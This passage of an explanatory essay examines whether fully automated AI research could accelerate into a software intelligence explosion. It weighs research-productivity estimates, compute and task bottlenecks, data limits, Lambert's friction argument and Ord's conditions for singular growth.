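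The choice matters much less for corn. Yields of the four crops in the study roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so measuring growth in bushels instead of percentages would still leave a roughly 26-fold fall in research productivity, compared with 52-fold.

If λ is 1, as Bloom and his co-authors assume, r is 1/β, which is 5 for chips and about 0.14 for corn. A fully automated feedback loop would accelerate if AI software were like chips and slow down if it were like corn. Forecasters therefore can't take one typical value of r from the historical record and apply it to AI.

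Patents are another way to count ideas. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study of patenting by all US firms over 45 years. The average number of patents per unit of research input rose, and the study found no systematic decline in patenting after allowing for research inputs. Firms that produced more patents also had faster growth in labour productivity, and that relationship stayed fairly steady.

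This conflicts with the title of Bloom et al.'s paper, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", more than with its data. A firm can produce more patents per researcher while each percentage point of economic growth takes more researchers. Changes in patent law can also change the number of patents when research stays the same. For a model of takeoff, how much AI systems improve matters more than how many separate ideas the improvement took.

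### Whether researchers caused the growth

A fall in research productivity does not show that research effort matters. If a technology improved by 2% a year for reasons unrelated to research while the number of researchers grew, research productivity would still fall. Bostrom's equation fits any history of effort and progress, so its fit does not show that effort matters either.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tested whether effort matters by fitting Jones's formula to the US data for 1948 to 2014, allowing for random variation. They estimated r at about 0.25, close to the 0.27 they got by dividing the growth rate of productivity (1.41% a year) by that of research effort (5.15%).

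The separate exponents were much less certain. The best fit had a λ of 1.33 (standard error about 0.8) and a β of 5.42 (standard error about 2.5). The data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on growth. If λ were zero, chance would still produce a fit this favourable to Jones's formula about 13% of the time.

λ and β are hard to estimate separately, partly because productivity and the number of researchers both rose fairly smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data are only as informative for this purpose as about three years of unrelated observations. Many pairs of exponents fit equally well. For example, λ = 0.6 with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.3 with β = 0.25 both give an r of 1.2 and predict 6% growth when effort grows by 5% a year.

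These data provide little support for the belief that research drives growth, but they do not show that research is useless. There may be other good reasons for the belief. The estimate of r is reliable only if research does drive growth.

Computer chess provides a better test because its research effort was less steady. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test changes by having versions of it play one another on volunteers' computers. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of these tests per day and compared it with 255 measurements of the program's efficiency. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If effort had no effect, chance would produce a fit this good only about 0.4% of the time.

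The chess data also show that a simple ratio of growth rates can be misleading. Stockfish became 55% more efficient each year while testing grew by 23%, which would put r at 2.4. That is above the threshold for acceleration and almost three times the estimate from the full data, which is below the threshold.

The survey had far less data on other kinds of software. Its estimates for computer vision, learning by trial and error, logic solvers and linear programming, which Eth and Davidson used, each rely on a single average rate of progress. For each estimate, Erdil and his co-authors started with a wide range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 37.5, and used the average rate to narrow it. The resulting 90% intervals all include 1 except the one for logic solvers, which runs from 1.3 to 6.9.

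### Counting research effort

Every estimate of r also depends on which research counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions of chip research, and research productivity fell 8-fold under the narrowest and 26-fold under the broadest. Counting only Intel's research would make the fall 347-fold, but this is a poor measure of chips in general because Intel was a young company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, and its spending then grew far faster than the industry's.

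For cotton, research productivity fell by 3.4% a year if only research on better seeds is counted, but rose by 1.3% a year if research on protecting crops is included.

The choice of wages also matters. More people now attend college, so the average graduate may be less talented than in the past, and the earnings data may understate how much the pay of equally able researchers has risen. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, therefore repeated the calculation with annual wage growth one percentage point higher. This lowered β for the whole economy to 2.5 but left it at 0.2 for chips.

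For some technologies, the researchers could not measure research effort. They wanted to include the price of light, which has fallen sharply over the past two centuries, but the fall came from research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and other things, and they did not know how to add it all up. Their examples are therefore technologies with unusually clear boundaries, which may not be typical.

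AI software does not have such clear boundaries. According to a reader's summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counts of research papers leave out ideas from other fields, and counts of laboratory staff leave out the contributions of academics.

Progress can be just as hard to measure. Economists calculate a country's productivity by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from its output, so errors in any of those figures affect the result. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of China's annual productivity growth from 1978 to 2004, 3.6% and about zero. Dividing these by the same growth in research would give very different values of r.

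### Delayed results and promising fields

Research can take years to raise productivity. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and his co-authors divide each year's growth by the number of researchers in the same year. Research adds to a stock of knowledge, which raises productivity over a long period and can lose value. Alston and Pardey use data from farming, which has unusually detailed records.

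Suppose a country doubles its crop research in 2000, and the new seeds take 15 years to reach farms. Research productivity would appear to halve in 2000 and stay low until 2015, even if every researcher achieved as much as before. If effort instead grows at a steady rate, today's effort is always the same multiple of the effort 15 years earlier, so a constant delay changes the measured level of research productivity but not its trend.

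Some research effort also goes to replacing lost knowledge. If pests adapt to a resistant variety of wheat, for example, breeders have to develop a new one just to keep yields where they are. Growth rates do not show the decline this work prevents. Research productivity could therefore fall because there is more to maintain, even if new ideas are no harder to find.

Effort can also respond to progress. Investors often put more money into a field when it looks promising, so a burst of progress may attract researchers rather than result from their work. In chess, developers may have run more tests because they had good ideas to try. If so, the estimated λ overstates the effect of the tests. The estimate can instead be too low if governments spend more on problems that have become harder. Erdil and his co-authors looked for a way to correct for this feedback in the chess data but did not find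 one.

### Renewable energy and Wright's law

Grace's renewable energy example in *Superintelligence 6* seems to count against the idea that effort drives progress. Government funding jumped for a political reason after the 1979 oil crisis, but she saw little sign of this in the progress curves, some of which were almost straight.

However, the effect may have been too small to see. Suppose the energy a technology provides per dollar normally rises by 7% a year, λ is 0.6, and government funding triples for five years. If governments pay for all the research, progress speeds up to about 13.5% a year, and after five years the technology provides 34% more energy per dollar than it would have otherwise. If they pay for only a quarter of the research, total effort rises by half, and the gain is only 9%. That would be hard to see on a chart covering several decades, especially if the results arrived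 gradually.

Another possible explanation is that research funding was not the main cause of progress. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law extends this pattern to other products:

**cost per unit = C₁ × X^(−w)**

Here X is the total number of units produced so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how quickly the cost falls. If the cost falls 20% with each doubling of X, w is about 0.32. The cost might fall because workers and managers learn from experience, or because larger factories use better machines. Either way, a smooth rise in production would lead to a smooth fall in cost, even if research funding rose and fell.

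Wright's law is mathematically close to Jones's formula. If λ is 1 and a technology has advanced far beyond its starting point, A in Jones's formula is roughly proportional to total past research raised to the power 1/β. Under both rules, then, a technology improves by a fixed percentage each time a running total doubles, though the total is research in Jones's formula and production in Wright's law.

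When research and production grow together, Wright's law and Jones's formula can fit the same cost curve equally well. Suppose both have long grown by 20% a year, and cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total production under Wright's law, or of total research under Jones's formula. If research spending then stays level for ten years while production keeps growing at the same rate, cost falls by about 44% under Wright's law but by only 28% under Jones's formula. If research stopped completely, cost would still fall by 44% under Wright's law but would not fall at all under Jones's formula.

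To separate the effects of research and production, economists need records of cost, research and production from a period in which research and production grew at different rates. Grace compared progress only with government funding, so her example can't show whether production explains the smooth curves. Even a close match between progress and production would leave some doubt, because cheaper products sell better, so falling costs can raise production, and higher sales can pay for more research.

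Whether production drove past progress matters for takeoff because a huge increase in the number of AI researchers would not quickly bring a matching increase in factories. If production drove progress in chips, improvements would depend largely on how fast companies could make chips. Software isn't manufactured, but developers may still learn from training and running models in ways that extra researchers can't replace.

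### Tests that could separate the explanations

The clearest evidence would come from events that change research, production or computing power without changing the others. A third possibility is that a technology improves at a steady pace because of progress elsewhere, whatever its own researchers or factories do. The explanations make different predictions:

| Event | If research drives progress | If production drives progress | If progress comes from elsewhere |
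|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding triples | speeds up | no change | no change |
| A subsidy triples production | no change | speeds up | no change |
| Research stops but production continues | stops | continues | continues |

Real technologies probably combine all three, so a test would have to measure how much each one contributes.

The oil crisis was an imperfect test. It helps that governments raised funding in response to the crisis, not because solar cells had suddenly become promising. But expensive oil also made solar power more attractive to buyers and private investors, so production and private research could have risen too. A better test would use a change that affects only research. For example, a funding agency might score 1,000 proposals and fund the best 200. The proposals just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally good, so later differences between those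 projects would mostly be due to the funding.

A sudden change in effort could also make it possible to estimate λ and β separately. With the two pairs of exponents that give an r of 1.2, doubling research effort immediately makes progress 52% faster if λ is 0.6, but only 23% faster if λ is 0.3. The faster progress then uses up ideas more quickly, so the extra speed fades. If effort otherwise keeps growing by 5% a year, half of the extra speed is gone after about 17 years in the first case and 40 years in the second.

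Few funding records are long and detailed enough to show this, but it would happen much faster in AI. If research effort triples every year and λ is 0.6, half of the extra speed would disappear in about nine months. AI companies could therefore learn more from a few years of careful records than economists can from decades of crop data.

Comparing laboratories with unequal computing power could show how much of AI progress comes from researchers and how much from chips. If a laboratory with a tenth of the chips kept finding equally good algorithms, computing power would probably not be a serious bottleneck for research. But the smaller laboratory might have better researchers, or it might be copying the larger one. A company could avoid both problems by giving randomly chosen teams twice as much computing power for several months while keeping their staff the same.

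*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers which observations would make a software intelligence explosion seem more likely. The author would count it as strong evidence if AI progress kept accelerating after chip production neared its limits, because growth in computing power could no longer explain the acceleration. Randomised studies showing compounding gains from research labour would also be strong evidence. A laboratory that made up for fewer chips with more talented staff, as the author thinks Anthropic has done, would be medium-strength evidence.

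Large productivity gains from AI coding tools would matter less, because the author expects progress to depend mainly on research taste (judgement about which ideas are worth trying) once AI does all the research.

The author would also treat important new algorithms from academics with only a few chips, or from Chinese laboratories under effective export restrictions, as strong evidence about how much computing power research needs. It would be similarly strong evidence if methods developed in small experiments worked equally well in large training runs. New algorithms from outside the leading laboratories may be hard to interpret, because a leading laboratory may have made the same discovery earlier and kept it secret.

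The author expects weaker evidence about whether ideas will run out before superintelligence. Steady intervals between major breakthroughs would be mild evidence for an intelligence explosion, as would signs that the brain uses much more efficient learning methods than present AI. But past progress is weak evidence of how hard it is to find ideas that nobody has looked for.

One reader of the post doubted that we could learn much about an explosion from human research, because superintelligence might depend on an ability that AI systems can improve but people hardly can, such as learning from far fewer experiments. Similarly, studying the years before COVID-19 existed would not have revealed how fast it could spread. The author agreed that this could be true late in an explosion but expected the first AI researchers to work much like a very large human workforce. In that case, an explosion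 is less likely to start if extra human researchers bring little progress. The reader replied that a later advance could still start one.

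## Computing power, data and tasks AI cannot do

In Jones's formula, doubling the research staff speeds up progress by the same percentage whether a laboratory starts with ten researchers or ten million. This may not hold for AI, because a company that automates research could increase its number of researchers much faster than its supply of chips for running experiments. Once all the chips were busy, more researchers would add very little, so the shortage of chips would cap the speed of progress rather than divide it by some factor.

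### How a scarce input limits progress

Economists often describe such limits with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES for short. For research that needs labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K, the function is

**F = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))**

F is the combined research effort and replaces L in Jones's formula. The weight γ (gamma) sets the importance of computing power relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other.

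If both weights are 1/2 and σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to F = 2KL/(K + L). A laboratory with one unit of each input produces one unit of research effort. With the same chips, doubling the labour raises this to 1.33 units, multiplying the labour by 100 raises it to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2.

If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, because enough extra thought can make up for any shortage of experiments. The table shows research effort for equal weights and one unit of computing power:

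| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | unlimited | unlimited |

The column for σ = 0.83 matches an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where output levels off at about 32 times its starting value. Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but with equal weights that ceiling is 2 times the starting value for σ = 0.5, 32 times for σ = 0.83 and 512 times for σ = 0.9. Showing that σ is below 1 is therefore not enough to show that a shortage of chips would stop progress soon.

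The ceiling also depends on which input is scarce at the start. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a laboratory has ten units of computing power for each unit of labour. Unlimited labour would then multiply its output by 11. If it instead has ten units of labour for each unit of computing power, unlimited labour would raise its output by only 10%.

### When progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips

Whitfill and Wu put the CES function into Jones's formula to find out when fully automated research would produce a software intelligence explosion. They hold the number of chips fixed, so only better algorithms can increase the AI workforce. In terms of r, the returns to research, their conditions are:

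| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times the weight on labour is above 1 |
| Below 1 | ideas get easier to find as software improves |

When σ is below 1, research effort levels off at a ceiling. Progress can then keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier, meaning β is negative. But if β is negative, a fixed number of human researchers could also produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

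In the middle case, computing power weakens the feedback loop without imposing a ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses an elasticity of 1 and a weight of about two-thirds on computing power. A 1% increase in AI labour then raises research effort by only a third of a percent, so r has to exceed 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists that article's central estimate of r for language models as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Dividing by three gives 0.63, with a range of 0.36 to 1.07.

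An elasticity σ below 1 doesn't rule out a temporary acceleration. Suppose r is 3, σ is 0.83 and the weights are equal. At first, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to research effort, and 3 × 0.5 is above 1, so progress speeds up. By the time AI labour has grown 32-fold, 1% more labour adds only a third of a percent, and 3 × 1/3 is 1, so the acceleration ends. Research effort is then about four times its starting level, far below its ceiling of 32 times that level.

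### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how companies divided their budgets between people and chips. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and assumed that AI did none of the research during that period.

The method relies on price changes. Suppose the price of computing power falls by half while wages stay the same. A company that wants the most research for its money will buy more computing power per employee, and the size of the increase depends on σ. If σ is 2, it buys four times as much per employee, so computing power takes a larger share of the budget. If σ is 0.5, it buys only 41% more, and computing power takes a smaller share.

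Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using two definitions of K. The first is the amount of computing power available for research. The second is the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models, so doubling both its research computing power and the size of its largest training runs leaves K unchanged.

| What computing power is counted in | Estimate of σ | Standard error |
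|---|---|---|
| Total computation | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments near the largest scale | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The first estimate implies that AI researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips, and the second that they could hardly do so at all. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions.

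The estimates disagree because computation became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much. Companies spent more on computing power relative to wages. If they were buying computation, they bought much more of something that had become cheap, which suggests computation can replace labour. If they were buying large experiments, they spent more on something that had become expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

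Neither estimate is reliable. The first uses better data, but adjusting for the size of the largest models changed its result, which should not have happened if total computation were the right measure. The second depends heavily on a guess about how much computing power went to research. Whitfill and Wu took their only figure from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

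If the ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, that would not make the estimates wrong. But if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, because a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Other data suggest that the ratio is at least hard to determine. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments.

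The wages and staff numbers are rough too. Some wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu got similar results when they varied their assumptions, but the two methods disagreed every time.

Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They suggest randomised trials inside companies, which would cost less with AI labour than with people. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

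Asking managers about a doubling may not reveal much, however. With equal weights and equal starting amounts, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. Few managers could tell these increases apart, although the two elasticities imply very different results from a millionfold increase. Questions about larger changes would be more informative. If a team lost nine-tenths of its computing power, its output would fall to 18% of the old level with σ = 0.5 but only to 43% with σ = 2.

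### Cheaper and better experiments

Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed stock of chips would make an explosion less likely, so they lowered their range for r to between 0.5 and 2. But they describe several ways automated researchers could get more from the same chips.

Better algorithms reduce the computation that experiments need. If a new method lets a company train an equally capable model with half the computation, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that kind. The same gain may also let its other chips run twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs have then doubled, so research effort doubles whatever the elasticity, and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1.

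In Whitfill and Wu's second method, better algorithms do not reduce the number of chips needed for an experiment at the largest scale. Companies usually use such improvements to train more capable models with the same amount of computation, rather than equally capable models with less. A company could instead experiment on models of fixed ability, but this would help only if the results also held for the larger models it wanted to build.

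Small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If AI researchers could usually make such predictions, they could skip most large experiments.

Evidence about past algorithms is less encouraging. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without certain innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6. Small experiments could therefore easily have underestimated the most important innovations, and progress might have been very slow if computing power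 had not grown.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula, capability = T × min(A, T), where T is training computation and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Any further improvement in A adds no capability until the company gets more chips.

Gundlach's result may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Computing power was growing every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that worked at the next scale and little reason to refine methods for the old one. An automated workforce with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to refine methods for the scale it had. On the other hand, Eth and Davidson note that each new scale may have opened up new ideas that were easy to find, and these would run out if the scale stopped changing.

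A later article by Forethought considers the case where algorithms improve only half as fast without growth in training computation. That would halve r, which Forethought thinks could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion. For example, halving r from 1.4 to 0.7 would turn an accelerating loop into one that slows down.

AI researchers could also waste less computing power on experiments. They could find bugs before a run starts, test the most promising ideas first, stop a run once its result is clear, and compare each result with everything already known. These gains might be large, but they are limited. If a tenth of today's experiments are useful, perfect choices would make the same chips at most ten times as productive.

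Finally, Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers could shift toward work that needs fewer large experiments, such as better prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps). Researchers might even replace machine learning with systems they design explicitly. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that progress could still be slower with these workarounds than with more chips.

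### When AI can do only part of the work

Tasks that AI cannot do cap the speed of research, as scarce chips do. If AI does 80% of a researcher's work instantly and the researcher does the other 20% at the old speed, the whole job takes a fifth as long. Better AI cannot shorten the job further unless it takes over some of the remaining 20%.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law:

**speed-up = 1 / [(1 − a) + a/s]**

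Here a is the share of the work that AI does, and s is how many times as fast AI does it.

| Share of work AI does | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI does half the research work, increasing its speed from 10 to 100 times that of humans barely speeds up the research overall. If it does 99% of the work, the same increase raises the overall speed-up from 9 times to 50 times. A laboratory may therefore see modest gains from AI for years, then much larger ones as the last tasks are automated.

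The fivefold and twentyfold limits assume that researchers need every task in fixed proportions. If they can partly make up for one kind of work with another, the limits are higher. A team that is short of good judgement about which ideas to try might, for example, let AI test more of them. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, whose author is Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, the most that a fixed human staff can achieve with unlimited AI labour is

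**maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))**

This σ measures substitution between research tasks, not between labour and chips. If σ is 0, the formula gives the limits of 5 and 20. They rise to 25 and 400 if σ is 0.5, and to about 60 and 2,200 if it is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. He takes that value from a model of the whole economy because nobody has measured σ for AI research.

The limits also move each time AI learns to do more tasks. In *An apple-picking model for AI R&D* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI improvements to apples at different heights on a tree. A new AI agent quickly picks every apple it can reach, and people then have to pick the higher ones until a better agent arrives. Each generation of agents brings a single jump in progress, followed by diminishing returns. If this is how partial automation works, a burst of discoveries just after a release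 is weak evidence of how long the faster pace will last.

### More kinds of task and cheaper work on each

Tadepalli uses his model to ask whether a software intelligence explosion could start before AI can do every research task. He finds that an explosion requires both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) and efficiency (how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power) to improve fast enough, because neither can make up for a lack of the other.

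Consider a laboratory with 100 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 300, and suppose it needs every task in fixed proportions:

| Tasks AI can do | AI labour, in researchers | Total output, in researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 300 | 400 |
| 95% | 300 | 400 |
| 75% | 3,000 | 400 |
| 95% | 3,000 | 2,000 |

At the start, the human researchers work on the quarter of tasks that AI cannot do, and the laboratory makes full use of everyone. Raising the share of tasks AI can do to 95% does not increase output on its own, because the same 300 units of AI labour have to cover more tasks. Nor does making AI ten times as efficient, because people still limit the quarter of the work that AI cannot do. Making both changes multiplies output by five.

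Tadepalli then derives a separate value of r for each kind of improvement, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. For efficiency, he uses the same ratio of growth rates as Eth and Davidson. He estimates, partly from falling prices for models of fixed ability, that the work AI can do with a given amount of computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at leading laboratories has grown almost as fast, about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

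Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in about half of its attempts. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He then estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, using the time people needed for 96 of METR's test tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

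The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software, since more computing power produced the rest, and he arrives at an r of 3.45 for capability. This is well above the threshold, but the uncertainty is large:

| Kind of improvement | Central estimate of r | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
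| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

To get the last column, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since it had the lower r in 80% of the simulations. Knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the calculation.

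The estimate for capability may be too high. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the central estimate depends on those 15. r falls to about 1.4 if Tadepalli fits the same curve to tasks longer than one hour, or if researchers need all tasks in fixed proportions. With both changes, r is about 0.5 and people would remain the bottleneck.

METR's tasks are also easier to automate than most research, because each has a clear goal and can be scored by a program. A model that completes an eight-hour programming task may still fail at an eight-hour task that requires deciding what to work on. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI models generally beat people on optimisation problems but pass few tests of complex debugging, so a task's length alone does not determine whether AI can do it.

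Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, since the chips in it only run AI researchers. A laboratory could therefore meet both of his conditions and still face the ceiling that Whitfill and Wu studied. The model may also understate progress in one respect. AI might become much better than any person at choosing research directions, but the model counts this only as doing an existing task more efficiently.

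### Data and training environments

Even with enough chips and no tasks that need people, AI systems would still need data to learn from. One reader of Epoch AI's newsletter cites this as a main reason not to expect an explosion from software alone. The reader argues that public text stopped giving large returns years ago and that developers kept up the pace by finding new sources of data. They first paid people to rate answers, then built training environments, in which a model practises tasks and a program scores the results.

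The reader expects that by the time AI can automate research, developers will have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments for every kind of knowledge work. To go further, an AI system would have to exceed that "huge amount of effort". Artificial data could help, but most of it covers subjects such as programming, where a computer can easily check the answers.

Another reader adds that much of the measured progress in software may come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues list the same possibility among the best evidence against an acceleration. If removing low-quality web pages let developers train a model with half the computation, the gain would count as algorithmic progress, but they could not repeat it many times. Estimates of r from a period with such gains would be too high for the future.

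Forethought accepts that a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research. Programming data are plentiful, but few records show how good researchers choose what to work on. Once AI has automated research, however, Forethought expects a lack of data to slow an explosion but not stop it. The explosion doesn't need an ever-growing supply of data, because better algorithms by definition achieve the same results with less computation or less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

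Better algorithms might also use data far more efficiently. People learn most jobs from far fewer examples than present AI systems need. If AI researchers discovered an equally efficient way of learning, they could collect the data for most other jobs within months. Forethought thinks a method discovered inside a data centre would work elsewhere, because learning methods usually carry over to new subjects even when trained models don't. For example, a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same training procedure can train networks to master either game.

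This reply assumes that AI can find such a method while it still learns inefficiently itself. Forethought identifies two obstacles to this. First, developers can improve today's data by copying the work of human experts, but no expert can provide examples of work that is better than any person's. AI would have to create that data itself, by thinking for longer or by designing harder problems whose answers it can check. Second, today's models learned about current methods from millions of human-written articles, tutorials and programs. Almost none would exist for a newly invented method, so AI might understand it less well than the one it replaced.

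Forethought argues that these delays would make each step longer without changing whether it is faster than the last. If successive doublings would have taken 6, 5 and 4.2 months, and getting better data adds 50% to each, they take 9, 7.5 and 6.3 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

The argument assumes that the need for better data makes every step 50% harder. If it instead made each step a further 30% harder than the one before, the three doublings would take 6, 6.5 and 7.1 months, and progress would slow down. Forethought gives reasons to expect the added difficulty to stay roughly constant, but no measurements. It does point out that data in many fields have already approached the level of human experts. If progress in those fields has not slowed, going beyond that level may add little difficulty.

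### Lambert's case for friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects many smaller obstacles to add up. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he agrees that AI is becoming central to AI development and expected 2026 to bring a big step forward. But he thinks progress over the following few years will be closer to linear than exponential, because each round of AI improving AI loses some of the gains.

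Lambert's main reason is that AI is best at improving one number at a time. An agent can run hundreds of experiments to lower a model's test loss, but a model with a lower loss is not always more useful. People who build leading models have to improve many abilities together without damaging any. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of the final stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He compares agents to AutoML, an earlier set of tools that searched automatically for better model designs. Those tools attracted great excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed how he worked.

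Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents, partly because copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas and partly because people can supervise only so many. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects the final bottlenecks to be the judgement of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments.

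The last source of friction is the company. Managers decide which projects get chips, and the projects compete with paying customers for the same computing power. Lambert doubts that a company would hand billions of dollars' worth of chips to AI agents and let them develop a new model on their own. He thinks this slows progress only slightly, but is relevant to people who fear a takeoff that nobody could interrupt.

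He argues from experience and does not estimate how much each kind of friction slows progress. Some kinds would only slow research by a fixed proportion. If office politics wastes a third of a laboratory's computing power every year, progress is slower but can still accelerate. Human supervision is a more serious limit because it caps output, as in Amdahl's law, but only while companies need people to supervise.

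Lambert's prediction of nearly straight-line progress therefore depends mostly on his claim that building a better model becomes harder about as fast as AI gets better at helping. He quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who called this a "complexity brake" and cited the fall in patents per person since the nineteenth century. Patent counts are weak evidence about AI because they do not measure how much each invention improves a technology. A better test would be whether AI agents can improve a whole model, across all the abilities its users care about, as well as they improve a single score.

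## Delays and limits on working in parallel

Bostrom's equation and Jones's formula both describe a smooth process, in which an AI system becomes a better researcher as soon as anyone finds an improvement. In practice, researchers have to test an idea, build it into a new model, train that model and put it to work. Until then, research continues with the old model. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

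Many feedback loops work in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the noise gets louder about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. A smooth equation describes steps this short well enough, but in AI research a step can last months or years.

In the earlier example with p = 2, intelligence starts at 1 and, under the smooth equation, becomes infinite after one year. If the system instead improves in yearly rounds, and works through each round at the speed it had when that round began, its intelligence is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. With monthly rounds, it is 6.9 after a year and about 5.9 million after 18 months.

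Neither of the stepped curves ever becomes infinite. Only finitely many rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Growth can therefore be super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, without being singular. The formula dI/dt = kI^p leaves no room for this, because any p above 1 gives singular growth. Ord's example of a smooth equation that does allow it is

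**dA/dt = A log A**

where A is capability. Suppose A starts at 2 and its logarithm doubles every year. A is then 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three and 65,536 after four. With p = 2 and the same initial speed, it would be infinite after about two years and one month.

Under A log A, successive doublings take about 12, 7, 5 and 4 months. They keep getting shorter, but so gradually that their total length grows without limit.

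Such growth could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of A, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. Ord notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the A log A equation to singular ones for that reason, and because he doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. But growth could easily be slower if researchers duplicated work or ideas got harder to find. Ord would treat A log A as a minor case if AI improved smoothly, but when improvement comes in rounds of fixed length, all super-exponential growth is non-singular.

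### The singularity theorem

Rounds need not have a fixed length. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times that successive rounds take, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ the gains they bring. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

**T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite**

**ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound**

If the rounds' durations add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are. If the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and capability passes every level by then.

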